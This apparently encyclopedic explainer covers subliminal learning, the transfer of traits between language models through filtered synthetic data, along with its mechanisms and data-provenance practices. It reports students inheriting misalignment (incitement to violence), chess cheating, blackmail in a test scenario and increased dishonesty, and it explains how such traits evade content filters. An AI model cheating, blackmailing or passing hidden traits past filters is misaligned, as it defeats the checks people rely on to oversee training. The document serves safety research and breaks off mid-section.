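# Hidden transfer of traits between language models and the safety of synthetic training data

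## What a model can inherit from the model that writes its training data

Trait transfer between language models occurs when a model trained on another model's output picks up one of that model's preferences, associations or dispositions. A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the tokens in the training text become more probable. If another model wrote the text, training makes the network behave more like that model. Developers usually want this, as when they train a small model on a large model's worked solutions to make it better at mathematics. But the trained model can also pick up traits the developer did not choose. Since 2025 researchers have shown that these can include traits that leave no readable sign in the training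 text, an effect they call subliminal learning.

Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote, rewrote, labelled or ranked. The model that produces or judges the data is the teacher, the model that trains on it is the student, and training a student to imitate a teacher is distillation. Developers use distillation to compress a large model, pass on a specific capability or produce training data (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026). It can also yield cheaper versions of a model, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The fine-tuning data of the open model Olmo 3, for example, contains answers written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, models from two other developers, according to *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, a research update from Google DeepMind's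 interpretability team.

Neither teacher nor student usually starts from nothing. Each begins as a copy of an already trained network, its base model, and two models share a base model if they start from the same weights. The developer then shapes the student by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on pairs of a prompt x and a response y. SFT minimises the loss

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

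where p is the student's probability for each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is large wherever the student gave a low probability to the token that the teacher in fact wrote. This is hard distillation. In soft distillation the target is the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens, which carries more information per position. Someone who downloads a finished dataset has only the text, and so can only do the hard kind.

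Changing every weight of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write as

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is one weight matrix of the base model, with d rows and k columns, and stays fixed during training. LoRA learns two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W₀, and W is the matrix that the fine-tuned model uses. The developer chooses the rank r and the constant α. A small r limits the update, because BA can shift the layer's output only along r directions, whatever the input, while α sets how strongly the update counts. With d and k both at 4,096 and r at 8, full fine-tuning would change about 16.8 million numbers in this one matrix, while LoRA learns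 65,536. The original subliminal-learning experiments on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) used rank 8. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) kept that rank and set α to 32, which multiplies BA by 4. The strength of subliminal learning varies with these settings.

Developers usually generate synthetic data first and filter it afterwards. Once a teacher is running, each extra response takes little compute, so they can generate more than the student needs and discard the bad ones. A rule or a second model can also check a finished response, whereas nobody has a list of the teacher's dispositions to check. Google DeepMind describes filtering as the natural strategy, given that SFT causes many of the behaviours that matter for safety. A content filter is a rule or model that removes examples because of what their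 text says or shows. Content filtering assumes that an unwanted trait can reach the student only if it shows somewhere in the text.

### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud and Minh Le of the AI company Anthropic led the study that broke this assumption. Their co-authors, as EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* reported, came from the non-profit Truthful AI, the University of California and the Warsaw University of Technology, among others. The team released a preprint in 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026. The main experiment ran like this:

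1. The researchers took GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and gave it a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's message. It opened "You love owls. You think about owls all the time", in the wording that Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, quote. The prompted model was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers. Nief and colleagues, who followed the procedure on open-weight models, give an example of such a request: more three-digit random numbers to follow 378, 232, 489 and 550.
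3. They filtered the completions. In the version that Nief and colleagues describe, the filter drops anything with the wrong format and anything that contains more than numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned a student on what remained. The student had the same base model as the teacher, and it never saw the system prompt.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite animal.

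The 12% matters as much as the 60% because fine-tuning a model on thousands of number lists may change how it answers questions about animals for reasons unrelated to owls. A comparison with untouched GPT-4.1 would not separate that effect from the transfer. The second student was trained in the same way on the same kind of lists, so the remaining difference comes from the teacher's system prompt. A matched control is a dataset or student made in the same way from a teacher without the trait, and a claim of trait transfer is hard to assess without one.

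Students picked up the teacher's preference from code as well as from numbers. Blank and colleagues also list chain-of-thought data, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, among the kinds of text that carry the effect.

An inherited preference for owls is harmless, but Cloud, Le and colleagues also ran the procedure with a misaligned teacher, one disposed to harmful behaviour that its developers would reject. The teacher again wrote number sequences, and this time the filter also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The students still inherited the misalignment. EFE describes their answers as explicit incitement to crime and violence. Hughes (2026) reported the result for Live Science in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, a headline that reflects the tone of the answers.

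### When the trait passes, and what exactly passes

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student derived from the same model, as with a GPT-4.1 teacher and a GPT-4.1 student. The owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a model in Alibaba's Qwen family. Dubiński and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of the original study, tested whether this held for a different trait. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters in strings of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. They then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, after removing every item that touched on counting letters or spelling. A student with the same base model rose to 44.1% on the counting task after training on these answers, while a matched control trained on the untouched model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6%. Nemotron, which has a different base, scored 9.5% after training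 on the same Qwen output, against 9.3% for its own control. Nemotron was able to learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. Blank and colleagues attribute the importance of a shared base to traces in the teacher's output that are specific to one model's weights.

Favourite animals are simple traits, as the original researchers cautioned, and much of the later work is about how far the effect extends. *Beyond Owls* reports that it extends to conditional behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, then trained students on its number sequences, which contained no names or French. The students answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another experiment, the researchers shifted a teacher's internal activations so that it cheated at a computer chess game, for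 example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for the controls.

Both results come from soft distillation, which tends to give stronger transfer. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the French experiment with the teacher's text alone, they needed 50 times as much data and got no more than 17.0%. They call their findings an existence proof and say they have not established how much such transfer matters in production, where datasets are larger and more varied and may overlap in content with the trait. That overlap could strengthen transfer, but they did not test this.

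The trait a student acquires can also differ from its teacher's. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that had been prompted to love or hate a given thing. Students of the cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, nearly as often as students of the cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). These students had acquired the topic of cats but mostly not the teacher's attitude. The attitude did make a difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on one teacher's numbers often also raises the probability of traits similar to the teacher's. Testing a student only for its teacher's exact trait may therefore miss part of what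 the student acquired.

### What a clean inspection can establish

These experiments show a safety problem with judging a dataset by its content, as people and filters do when they inspect it. The owl teacher's lists and the neutral teacher's lists both pass inspection because they contain only numbers, yet they produce different students. A developer who knows only that a dataset passed therefore cannot predict which student it will produce.

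It helps to put this in terms of odds. By Bayes' rule, a clean inspection should multiply the odds that the trait will transfer by

P(clean | the trait will transfer) / P(clean | the trait will not transfer)

For filtered number lists, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is also close to 1 and inspecting the lists barely changes the odds. The ratio falls well below 1 for a trait that would show in the text. If a rude teacher is rude in one answer out of ten, a thousand answers without rudeness are excellent evidence that this teacher is not rude, or at least was not while writing them. The argument implies that, for some traits, judging the data requires facts from outside the text: which model was the teacher, what dispositions it had, and whether the student shares its base model. It does not imply that most clean-looking data carries a hidden trait, and it gives no reason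 to stop filtering.

People are poor at predicting how training data will change a model, even when the data is ordinary prose. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automated search for fine-tuning datasets that look normal but change a model's behaviour in some unexpected way. They showed 64 datasets to machine-learning researchers. In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly predicted a behaviour that the data induces, where guessing would have given 50%. A frontier language model was right in 86%, so the datasets contained usable clues that people mostly missed. The paper also cites a case from outside the laboratory, a harmless-looking dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train its model Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out to increase the model's dishonesty. Ye and colleagues do not trace that effect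 to a trait of a teacher model.

### Visible, faintly visible and unrelated

A student model may resemble its teacher after training on filtered data because the trait was still clearly visible in the data, because it was faintly visible, or because it was transmitted through data whose content was unrelated to it. Only the last case is subliminal learning. People often confuse these cases, which call for different remedies.

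If the trait is visible in the training data, the student is imitating what it reads, and a better filter can help. This can happen even in filtered data, so a filter supports a claim of hidden transfer only for the trait it targeted. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studied agents, which are models that act by issuing commands to software, and filtered their training records for destructive commands. One of the teacher models preferred reversible actions. On tasks that called for a deletion, its students took the reversible route in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the baseline. The paper warns that this large effect may be ordinary imitation, because the filter removed signs of destructiveness but left signs of caution.

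A faintly visible trait is harder to deal with. The data contains examples of it that are too mild for a filter to catch, but together they may produce the full behaviour in the student. Google DeepMind uses the term "hereditary traits" for behaviours that seem to pass to a student from the teacher used in supervised fine-tuning. Its team trained Gemini 3 Flash on answers that the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data. The resulting model doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. These behaviours did not persist when the team kept the prompts but used the answers from Olmo's own training set. The team could not determine whether mild examples caused the behaviours or whether the student adopted a character suggested by the answers as a whole. It counted the result as evidence against subliminal learning because the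 two Gemini models started from different initial weights. Using a different base model for the student therefore does not protect against a faintly visible trait.

The remaining case is subliminal learning proper, where the content is unrelated to the trait. Even a perfect reader would find nothing about owls in the number lists, and the central question is whether the teacher and student share a base model. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to know when this case applies, because "unrelated" always means unrelated as far as some reader or filter can tell, and a stronger reader might find a hint that a weaker one missed. Number lists are a good test because they leave so little room for meaning, and even there the researchers removed 666 as a precaution. Customer-service conversations and coding-agent logs leave far more room, and a developer who finds an unexpected trait in the student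 often can't tell from the text alone whether the filter missed something or there was nothing to find.

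## How unrelated text can carry a trait

A language model uses largely the same weights to continue number lists and to answer questions about animals, so training it on number lists will usually change its answers about animals in some way. When the teacher's weights are close to the student's, a few lines of calculus explain much of why the student's answers move towards the teacher's rather than in an arbitrary direction. How the effect works in full-sized language models is less settled, and the proposed explanations partly conflict.

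### Why a student moves towards its teacher

Put all the student's weights in one long list, θ, and let the teacher's weights be θ + D, where D is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let f(θ) be the list of all the numbers that the model outputs on the training inputs. J is the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights, so its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as weight j changes. J′ is the transpose of J. When D is small,

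f(θ + D) ≈ f(θ) + JD

and the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JD. Suppose the student trains to reduce half the squared difference:

½‖f(θ) − f(θ + D)‖²

The teacher stays fixed, so the gradient of this error with respect to the student's weights is J′(f(θ) − f(θ + D)), which is about −J′JD. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, scaled by a small step size η. The student's first step is therefore

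ηJ′JD

The inner product of this step with D tells us whether it leads towards the teacher:

D′(ηJ′JD) = η‖JD‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step goes partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. It is at right angles only when JD is zero, which means that the teacher and student agree, to a first approximation, on every training input. The argument does not depend on the subject of the training inputs, so it applies to number lists as well as to essays about owls, provided the teacher's outputs on them differ from the student's.

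Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a result of this kind in the original study. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) interpret it as local, meaning it holds for the first step near a shared starting point.

Real pipelines train on sampled text and use the log loss, not squared error, but the argument still holds on average. For a single token, the gradient of the log loss with respect to the model's token scores is the student's probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the token the teacher wrote. Averaged over many tokens sampled from the teacher, this gradient approaches the student's probabilities minus the teacher's. A large text dataset thus gives a noisy version of the signal that soft distillation supplies directly. This is consistent with the much larger amount of text that Dubiński and colleagues needed in their French experiment.

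The result is about weights, and it does not prove that any particular behaviour will appear. Let g be the gradient of some behaviour with respect to the weights. The student's first step changes that behaviour by about ηg′J′JD, which can be positive, zero or negative. If the teacher acquired the trait by a small step along g itself, so that D = εg with ε small and positive, the change is ηε‖Jg‖², which cannot be negative. To first order, then, the student's step cannot reduce a trait that the teacher learned in one small step of training on that trait, but it may reduce the teacher's other traits.

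### An example with two weights

A model with two weights shows both the result and its limits. For an input (x₁, x₂), its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. The student's weights start at (0, 0) and the teacher's are (1, 0), so D = (1, 0). The student trains only on the input (1, 1). The probe, an input the student never trains on, is (1, 0) and stands for the question about animals.

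On the training input, the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0. The gradient of half the squared error is (0 − 1) × (1, 1) = (−1, −1), so a step of size 0.1 moves the student's parameters to (0.1, 0.1). The student's output on the probe rises from 0 to 0.1, closer to the teacher's output of 1, even though training used neither the probe nor the teacher's output on it.

If training continues, the student settles at (0.5, 0.5), where it matches the teacher's output on the training input exactly. Two more probes show what else happens on the way:

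| Probe | Teacher's answer | Student after one step | Student after many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

On the input (0, 1), the student acquires a response that the teacher does not have. On (1, −2), its answer moves away from the teacher's, even though its weights move closer to the teacher's throughout training. Training stops halfway because the output on (1, 1) depends only on the sum of the two weights, and the student's sum already matches the teacher's.

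A model with a different base encodes the same two inputs differently, with the training input as (1, −1) and the probe as (0, 1). This model also starts with weights of (0, 0) and trains towards the teacher's output of 1. One step moves its weights to (0.1, −0.1), which changes its output on the probe from 0 to −0.1, away from the teacher's. Its output on the training input rises from 0 to 0.2, the same as the first student's, so both learn the training data equally fast.

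In both models, the answer to the probe changes by the product of the step size, the error on the training input, and the inner product of the encoded training input and the encoded probe. That inner product is 1 in the first model and −1 in the second. A third encoding could have made it 0, or 1 again. So a student with a different base may still happen to move in the teacher's direction, but there is no longer a reason to expect it.

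### Many steps in small networks

Neural networks have a counterpart to that inner product, called a kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the kernel for a small experiment from the original study. The network takes images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as input. It has one output for each of the ten digits and some auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning, all computed from the same earlier layers. The teacher trains on labelled digits through the digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains only to reproduce the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise.

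The student was trained without digit images or labels, yet it classified 75.16% of test digits correctly. A student with different starting weights got 9.52%, about chance. When Li and colleagues froze the shared layers and trained only the auxiliary ones, accuracy was 8.37%, the same as without distillation. Training only the shared layers gave 73.11%. The student therefore learns to classify digits through the layers that both kinds of output use.

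The derivation doesn't extend this far, because training takes many steps and the teacher has moved a long way from its starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked at each step of a similar experiment whether the gradient for matching the teacher also pointed towards better digit recognition. It did on about 78% of steps, but the alignment was weak. The average cosine between the two gradients was about 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Their students ended at 55% accuracy on average, with single runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Li and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting each step into a part that always pushes towards the teacher's task and a remainder that behaves like noise. The first part accumulates over many steps, and they assume the noise cancels, which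 fits what both teams measured.

Zhang and Chen found two ways the transfer can fail. As their teacher moved further from the shared start, the student's accuracy first rose, because the teacher's outputs became more distinctive, and then fell. They attribute the fall to J changing along the way, so that steps computed from it no longer point back towards the teacher. The second failure resembles the student that stopped at (0.5, 0.5). They trained networks to recognise both digits and items of clothing, and corrupted the teacher so that it confused trousers with sandals. They then trained the students to match only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. Small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion. A narrow network with one hidden layer passed on about 41% of it, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. A shared starting point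 is therefore not enough for transfer, because the outputs the student trains on must also depend on the weights that hold the trait.

Li and colleagues looked for the same dependence in a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, by keeping the training procedure fixed and varying the prompts given to a teacher model biased towards cats. Students trained on the teacher's continuations of random numbers named the cat in 90.8% of answers. The figure was 63.1% when the prompts were random gibberish, 34.3% when they were medical questions, and about 3% without any bias. Li and colleagues argue that random sequences engage more of the network than specialised text does, so training on them overlaps with more of what the model does elsewhere. Three kinds of prompt are weak evidence for that explanation. The medical figure is still more than ten times the baseline, which shows that the trait can also pass through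 text on an ordinary-looking subject.

### Token entanglement

The derivation does not explain the owl experiment, where D is zero because the teacher differed from the student's base model only in its system prompt. An explanation has to show how a prompt about owls changes lists of numbers, and why training on those lists should reproduce the prompt's effect on answers to questions about animals.

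The earliest explanation involves the model's last layer. To score the possible next tokens, a language model compares its final internal state with a stored vector for each token. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the state has only thousands of dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Whatever raises the score of one token will therefore raise the scores of some others. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) call such tokens entangled, giving the example of "owl" and "087". They hypothesize that when the system prompt makes "owl" more probable, it also makes "087" slightly more probable, so "087" appears a little too often in the teacher's lists. Training on those lists would then raise the student's probability for "087", and with it the probability for "owl".

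A link like this should work without any training, and Zur and colleagues found that it often does. When they told Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved the number 23, its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. Prompts of this kind worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 of 18 for subliminal learning in the original study, and the two methods shared several successes and failures. The team also found that, for most animals in the original study's datasets, the entangled numbers appeared more often in that animal's lists than in other animals' lists.

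In their last test, Zur and colleagues tried to prevent the transfer. If improbable numbers carry the signal, a teacher that never writes improbable tokens should not transmit it, so they let GPT-4.1 nano sample only tokens to which it gave a probability above 5%. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. They concluded that improbable tokens contribute to the effect but do not fully explain it.

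Readers of the LessWrong copy of *It's Owl in the Numbers* raised two further problems. First, the original study had found that rearranging the numbers in the lists drastically reduced transfer. Rearranging doesn't change how often each number appears, so transfer should not have dropped if frequencies carried the trait. Second, even randomly chosen vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions does not by itself create strong links. The post had not measured whether the stored vectors for "owl" and "087" overlap. Blank and colleagues also object that a student with a preference for cats never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal. If training had only made the word more probable, the student would sometimes give that answer.

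Later measurements give entanglement a smaller role. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that entanglement has a causal effect when a preference travels through number lists, but not the dominant one. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that a "link" between an animal and a number can mean four things: the two may rise and fall together in the model's outputs, their stored vectors may point in similar directions, the animal may be readable from an internal state, or that state may control the answer. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others, and the prompting experiments mostly concern the first. The same paper also found an apparent reversal of the relationship in two Qwen models, which split a number into several tokens, but the reversal disappeared when numbers of the same length were compared.

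### Divergence tokens

Simon Schrodi and colleagues tested entanglement more directly in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026). According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi's team trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the trait, and the trait still passed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Schrodi's team also found that traits can pass without improbable tokens leaking into the data through random sampling. Nief and colleagues found similar evidence for cats, where transfer was strongest when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, so no improbable tokens could leak. For eagles, transfer was stronger with more random sampling, so leakage may still help with some traits.

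Schrodi and colleagues trace the signal to a small share of the data, which they call divergence tokens. Blank and colleagues describe these as positions where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. Suppose an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher have each written "412, 53". A 7 as the next digit carries information about the teacher's preference if the owl teacher would write 7 and the cat teacher 1, but not if both would write 7. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues masked the divergence tokens, leaving them out of the training loss.

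Nief and colleagues instead define the tokens as those on which the teacher and the student make different predictions. The two definitions sometimes pick out different positions. For example, if every animal-loving teacher would write 7 where the unprompted student would write 4, the position counts under the second definition but not the first. Under either definition, the text alone is not enough to find the tokens, because someone has to run the models and compare their predictions.

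This account fits the rearrangement result better than entanglement does. The digit a teacher would write next depends on everything before it, and rearranging the numbers destroys that context. But as Blank and colleagues observe, this account doesn't explain how a few diverging digits produce a general preference for owls.

### Steering vector distillation

Blank and colleagues propose that a system prompt acts on the teacher much as a steering vector would, and that training on the teacher's output installs a similar vector in the student. A steering vector is a fixed direction that someone adds to a model's residual stream to shift its behaviour, for example towards talking about cats. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its result as the model processes text.

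If that is right, it fills the gap in the derivation. Adding the same vector to the stream on every input has the same effect as changing a constant term in one of the network's layers. The prompted teacher then behaves like a model with slightly different weights, and that constant plays the role of D.

To test the proposal, the team defined two vectors:

v_teacher = average over x of [h_base(trait prompt + x) − h_base(neutral prompt + x)]

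v_student = average over x of [h_student(neutral prompt + x) − h_base(neutral prompt + x)]

Here x runs over the training prompts, and h is the residual stream at the marker that opens the model's answer. The teacher vector captures how the trait prompt changes the untrained base model. The student vector captures how training changed the student, with no trait prompt present. The definitions don't require the two vectors to align, but the cosine between the student's shift and the teacher vector rose steadily during training for every trait, while it stayed at about 0.1 for a matched control.

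Similarity between the two vectors does not show that either one causes the trait to transfer, so the researchers intervened on both. When they removed the teacher vector from the prompted teacher's activations as it wrote its lists, students trained on those lists showed almost none of the trait. They also added the vector to the base model's activations without the system prompt, and the resulting lists transmitted the preference. In the trained student, they replaced the activations' component along the student vector with the base model's value, which removed over half of the trait-related behaviour. Because some of it remained, Blank and colleagues do not claim that one vector accounts for the whole effect. Results were similar when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text, and when it had acquired its preference through fine-tuning.

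The account also suggests how unrelated data can transmit a trait. A vector that makes a model talk about cats changes its next-token probabilities in all text, including number lists, where the changes are unrelated to cats and reflect quirks of that model's weights. Filtering removes references to cats but leaves these changes in the data. A student with the same weights can match them by acquiring the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. Consistent with this, adding the teacher vector at one position in the base model lowered the loss per token on the teacher's number lists from 0.727 to 0.682, about a third of the reduction that the full system prompt gives.

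On this view, training should copy any steering vector, even a meaningless one. Blank and colleagues steered some teachers with random vectors, and the students learned those too, without any recognisable change in behaviour. If the model does not represent a prompt as a clear direction, the prompt's trait should not pass to the student. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how strongly the teacher vector could steer the base model towards the animal and how strongly a student acquired the preference from number lists. In Qwen2.5-7B the correlation was 0.752, but this is imprecise with only 16 points, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.9. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not steer the model towards those animals at all, and none of the four preferences passed to a student. The peacock preference did not transfer after two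 passes through the data despite strong steering, but it did after ten.

On this account, a shared base matters because different models represent concepts in different directions, and the quirks in one model's number lists do not lead another model to the same vector. Steering OLMo-3-7B with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting the lists of a Qwen teacher with the same trait. Training either model on the other's lists produced no transfer for cats, dogs or tigers. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, a 7B teacher's lists raised the cat preference by about 66 percentage points in a 7B student but by less than 1 point in students of four other sizes. These results are expected from the two-weight example, in which the model with the other encoding learned the training data equally well but learned nothing useful about the probe.

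### Where the explanations conflict

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, complicates this account. Blank and colleagues found that the gradient on a cat-loving teacher's lists has a small but consistent component along the teacher vector. Yet plain gradient descent did not transfer the preference, even after they tuned the learning rate to match the final training loss of Adam, the optimiser that reliably produces the effect. Adam scales each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients. They suggest that without this scaling, a few weights with very large gradients dominate the update. Nief and colleagues did get transfer from plain gradient descent after tuning it, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

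This fits poorly with the derivation, which assumes plain gradient descent. If an optimiser scales each weight separately, the inner product with D can be negative, so the guarantee doesn't cover the method that works best in practice. There is no formal contradiction, since "never negative" allows for an effect too small to notice, but the derivation is not an adequate explanation of the owl experiment. The pattern is reversed in the small digit networks, where plain gradient descent transmits the skill but training only the network's constant terms, the nearest thing to learning a steering vector, does not. The language models and the digit networks may therefore transmit traits by different mechanisms. Blank and colleagues leave the digit networks to future work. The effect in language models is also more fragile than the derivation would suggest, as it weakens or vanishes at some LoRA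 ranks and when the prompt changes between training and testing.

Hadley and Gultepe dispute the steering account, at least for teachers whose trait comes from a system prompt. Using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they compared students of prompted teachers with students of teachers that had a steering vector added. The students of steered teachers learned something close to the original vector, at the layer where the researchers had applied it. The students of prompted teachers showed no such match, although they acquired the preference at least as strongly. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Hadley and Gultepe got their reference vector by asking the model to talk about each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues got theirs from the trait prompt itself, and the two vectors may differ.

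Hadley and Gultepe avoided that problem in a second experiment by freezing all the student's weights and training only a single steering vector on the number lists. This transmitted the preference more strongly than LoRA did when the lists came from steered teachers, but it failed when they came from prompted teachers. Training could have found any vector at the chosen layer, so if one vector there could carry the prompt's effect, training should have found it. The test covered one layer in each of two models, and Blank and colleagues worked mainly with other models, so the results may disagree partly because the models differ. Hadley and Gultepe attribute the failure to the system prompt altering activations at every layer, which a single vector usually cannot reproduce.

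The two teams agree that the signal lies in quirks of the weights, not in hidden meaning. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if the lists encoded learned associations, such as cats with the number nine. They caution that this shows sensitivity to noise but does not establish that noise drives the effect in an unmodified model.

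*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) proposes that the student in effect recovers the teacher's system prompt. Its researchers made two changes to training that bring it closer to learning a new prompt. One was to train and test the student with the same extended system prompt. Both changes strengthened the effect and produced it in Llama 3 models that had shown little of it under standard training. The proposal is compatible with Hadley and Gultepe's objection, since a prompt can do more than a single vector. It is also compatible with much of what Blank and colleagues found, if one vector captures most of the prompt's effect when the preference is simple.

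## Tracing where model output enters training

On any of these accounts, a dataset's effect on a student depends on facts about the teacher that the text may not reveal, such as its weights and system prompt. A developer therefore has to record those facts while making the data, starting with a list of every point at which a model shaped it. People easily miss some of these points because they count only the text that a model wrote, but a model that chooses between two human answers has also shaped the data.

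| Entry point | What can pass to the student | What to record, besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Content, style, habits of refusal, and traits unrelated to the content | Source of the prompts, number of candidates per prompt, rule for keeping one |
| Reasoning traces | Ways of reaching or excusing an answer, even where the answer is acceptable | Whether the trace is exact, summarised or removed, and what summarised it |
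| Rewritten text | The rewriter's word choices, laid over a human author's content | The original text and the rewriting instruction |
| Synthetic documents | Facts, framings and associations, often in large volume | Seed material, generation prompt, training stage, share of the mixture |
| Agent transcripts | Which actions the model takes, in what order, and when it stops | Tools, environment, test of success, treatment of failed runs |
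| Preference labels | The judge's preferences, through choices among texts it did not write | Judge's prompt, scoring method, all candidates including rejected ones |
| Reward scores | Any feature that goes with a high score | Version of the reward, where it applied, which later datasets reused the outputs |

"The model" in the last column means the exact checkpoint, its base model, its system prompt, any fine-tuning or steering, and the sampling settings. A product name alone is not enough because, in the owl experiment, "GPT-4.1 wrote these lists" would describe both the owl teacher's data and the control data. Only the system prompt differed.

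### Responses in supervised fine-tuning

A developer who cannot trace everything at once has some reason to start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In another of its informal research updates, Google DeepMind described applying Gemini's usual SFT data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had gone through only pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The team compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces responses and learns from the scores they receive.

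The two versions behaved very similarly across the tests. One set posed ethical dilemmas and measured how often the model chose wrongly and how often it identified the scenario as a test. Others measured refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task in which a script timed the model's code. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised user prompts and used other models to look for unwanted behaviours in the output.

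Google DeepMind does not extend the finding to other model families and says it may not hold for future Gemini models. It also warns that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts are probably false alarms, which could make two models look more alike than they are. The finding concerns pretraining and SFT together, so it does not show how much SFT contributed. It also does not show that RL is harmless. If the model that wrote the SFT responses had gone through RL, the effects of that RL could reach the student through ordinary training text, which is one way a hereditary trait could arise.

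A small experiment by Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, illustrates that route. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had been trained to favour gambles and that sometimes made up justifications for its choices. Students trained on its reasoning and answers also learned to rationalise, even with a dataset of dilemmas in which either option was allowed, so a filter that checked the answers for violations would have found none. Students from the Gemma and Llama families learned to rationalise too, which suggests that the habit was transferred through the visible reasoning and did not require a shared base model.

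Not every trait passes this way. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) found that censorship in DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, was 45 points higher on China-sensitive questions than on matched controls. They then trained American open-weight models on its financial reasoning. The students improved at finance without becoming more censored. The study comes from a company, CTGT, reporting on models it built, and transfer was unlikely because teacher and student came from different developers and finance questions give a model little occasion to censor. Even so, the result illustrates that an entry in the inventory marks only a possible route for a trait, and that the entry should include the subject of the prompts.

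### Reasoning traces and agent transcripts

Reasoning traces contain more of a teacher's behaviour than its answers do, and developers of closed models usually show users only a summary of them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), a post about people who train models on the company's outputs without permission, describes a study of what difference the exact traces make. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the company trained two copies of the same student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one with the exact reasoning and the other with what an ordinary user sees, including the summaries.

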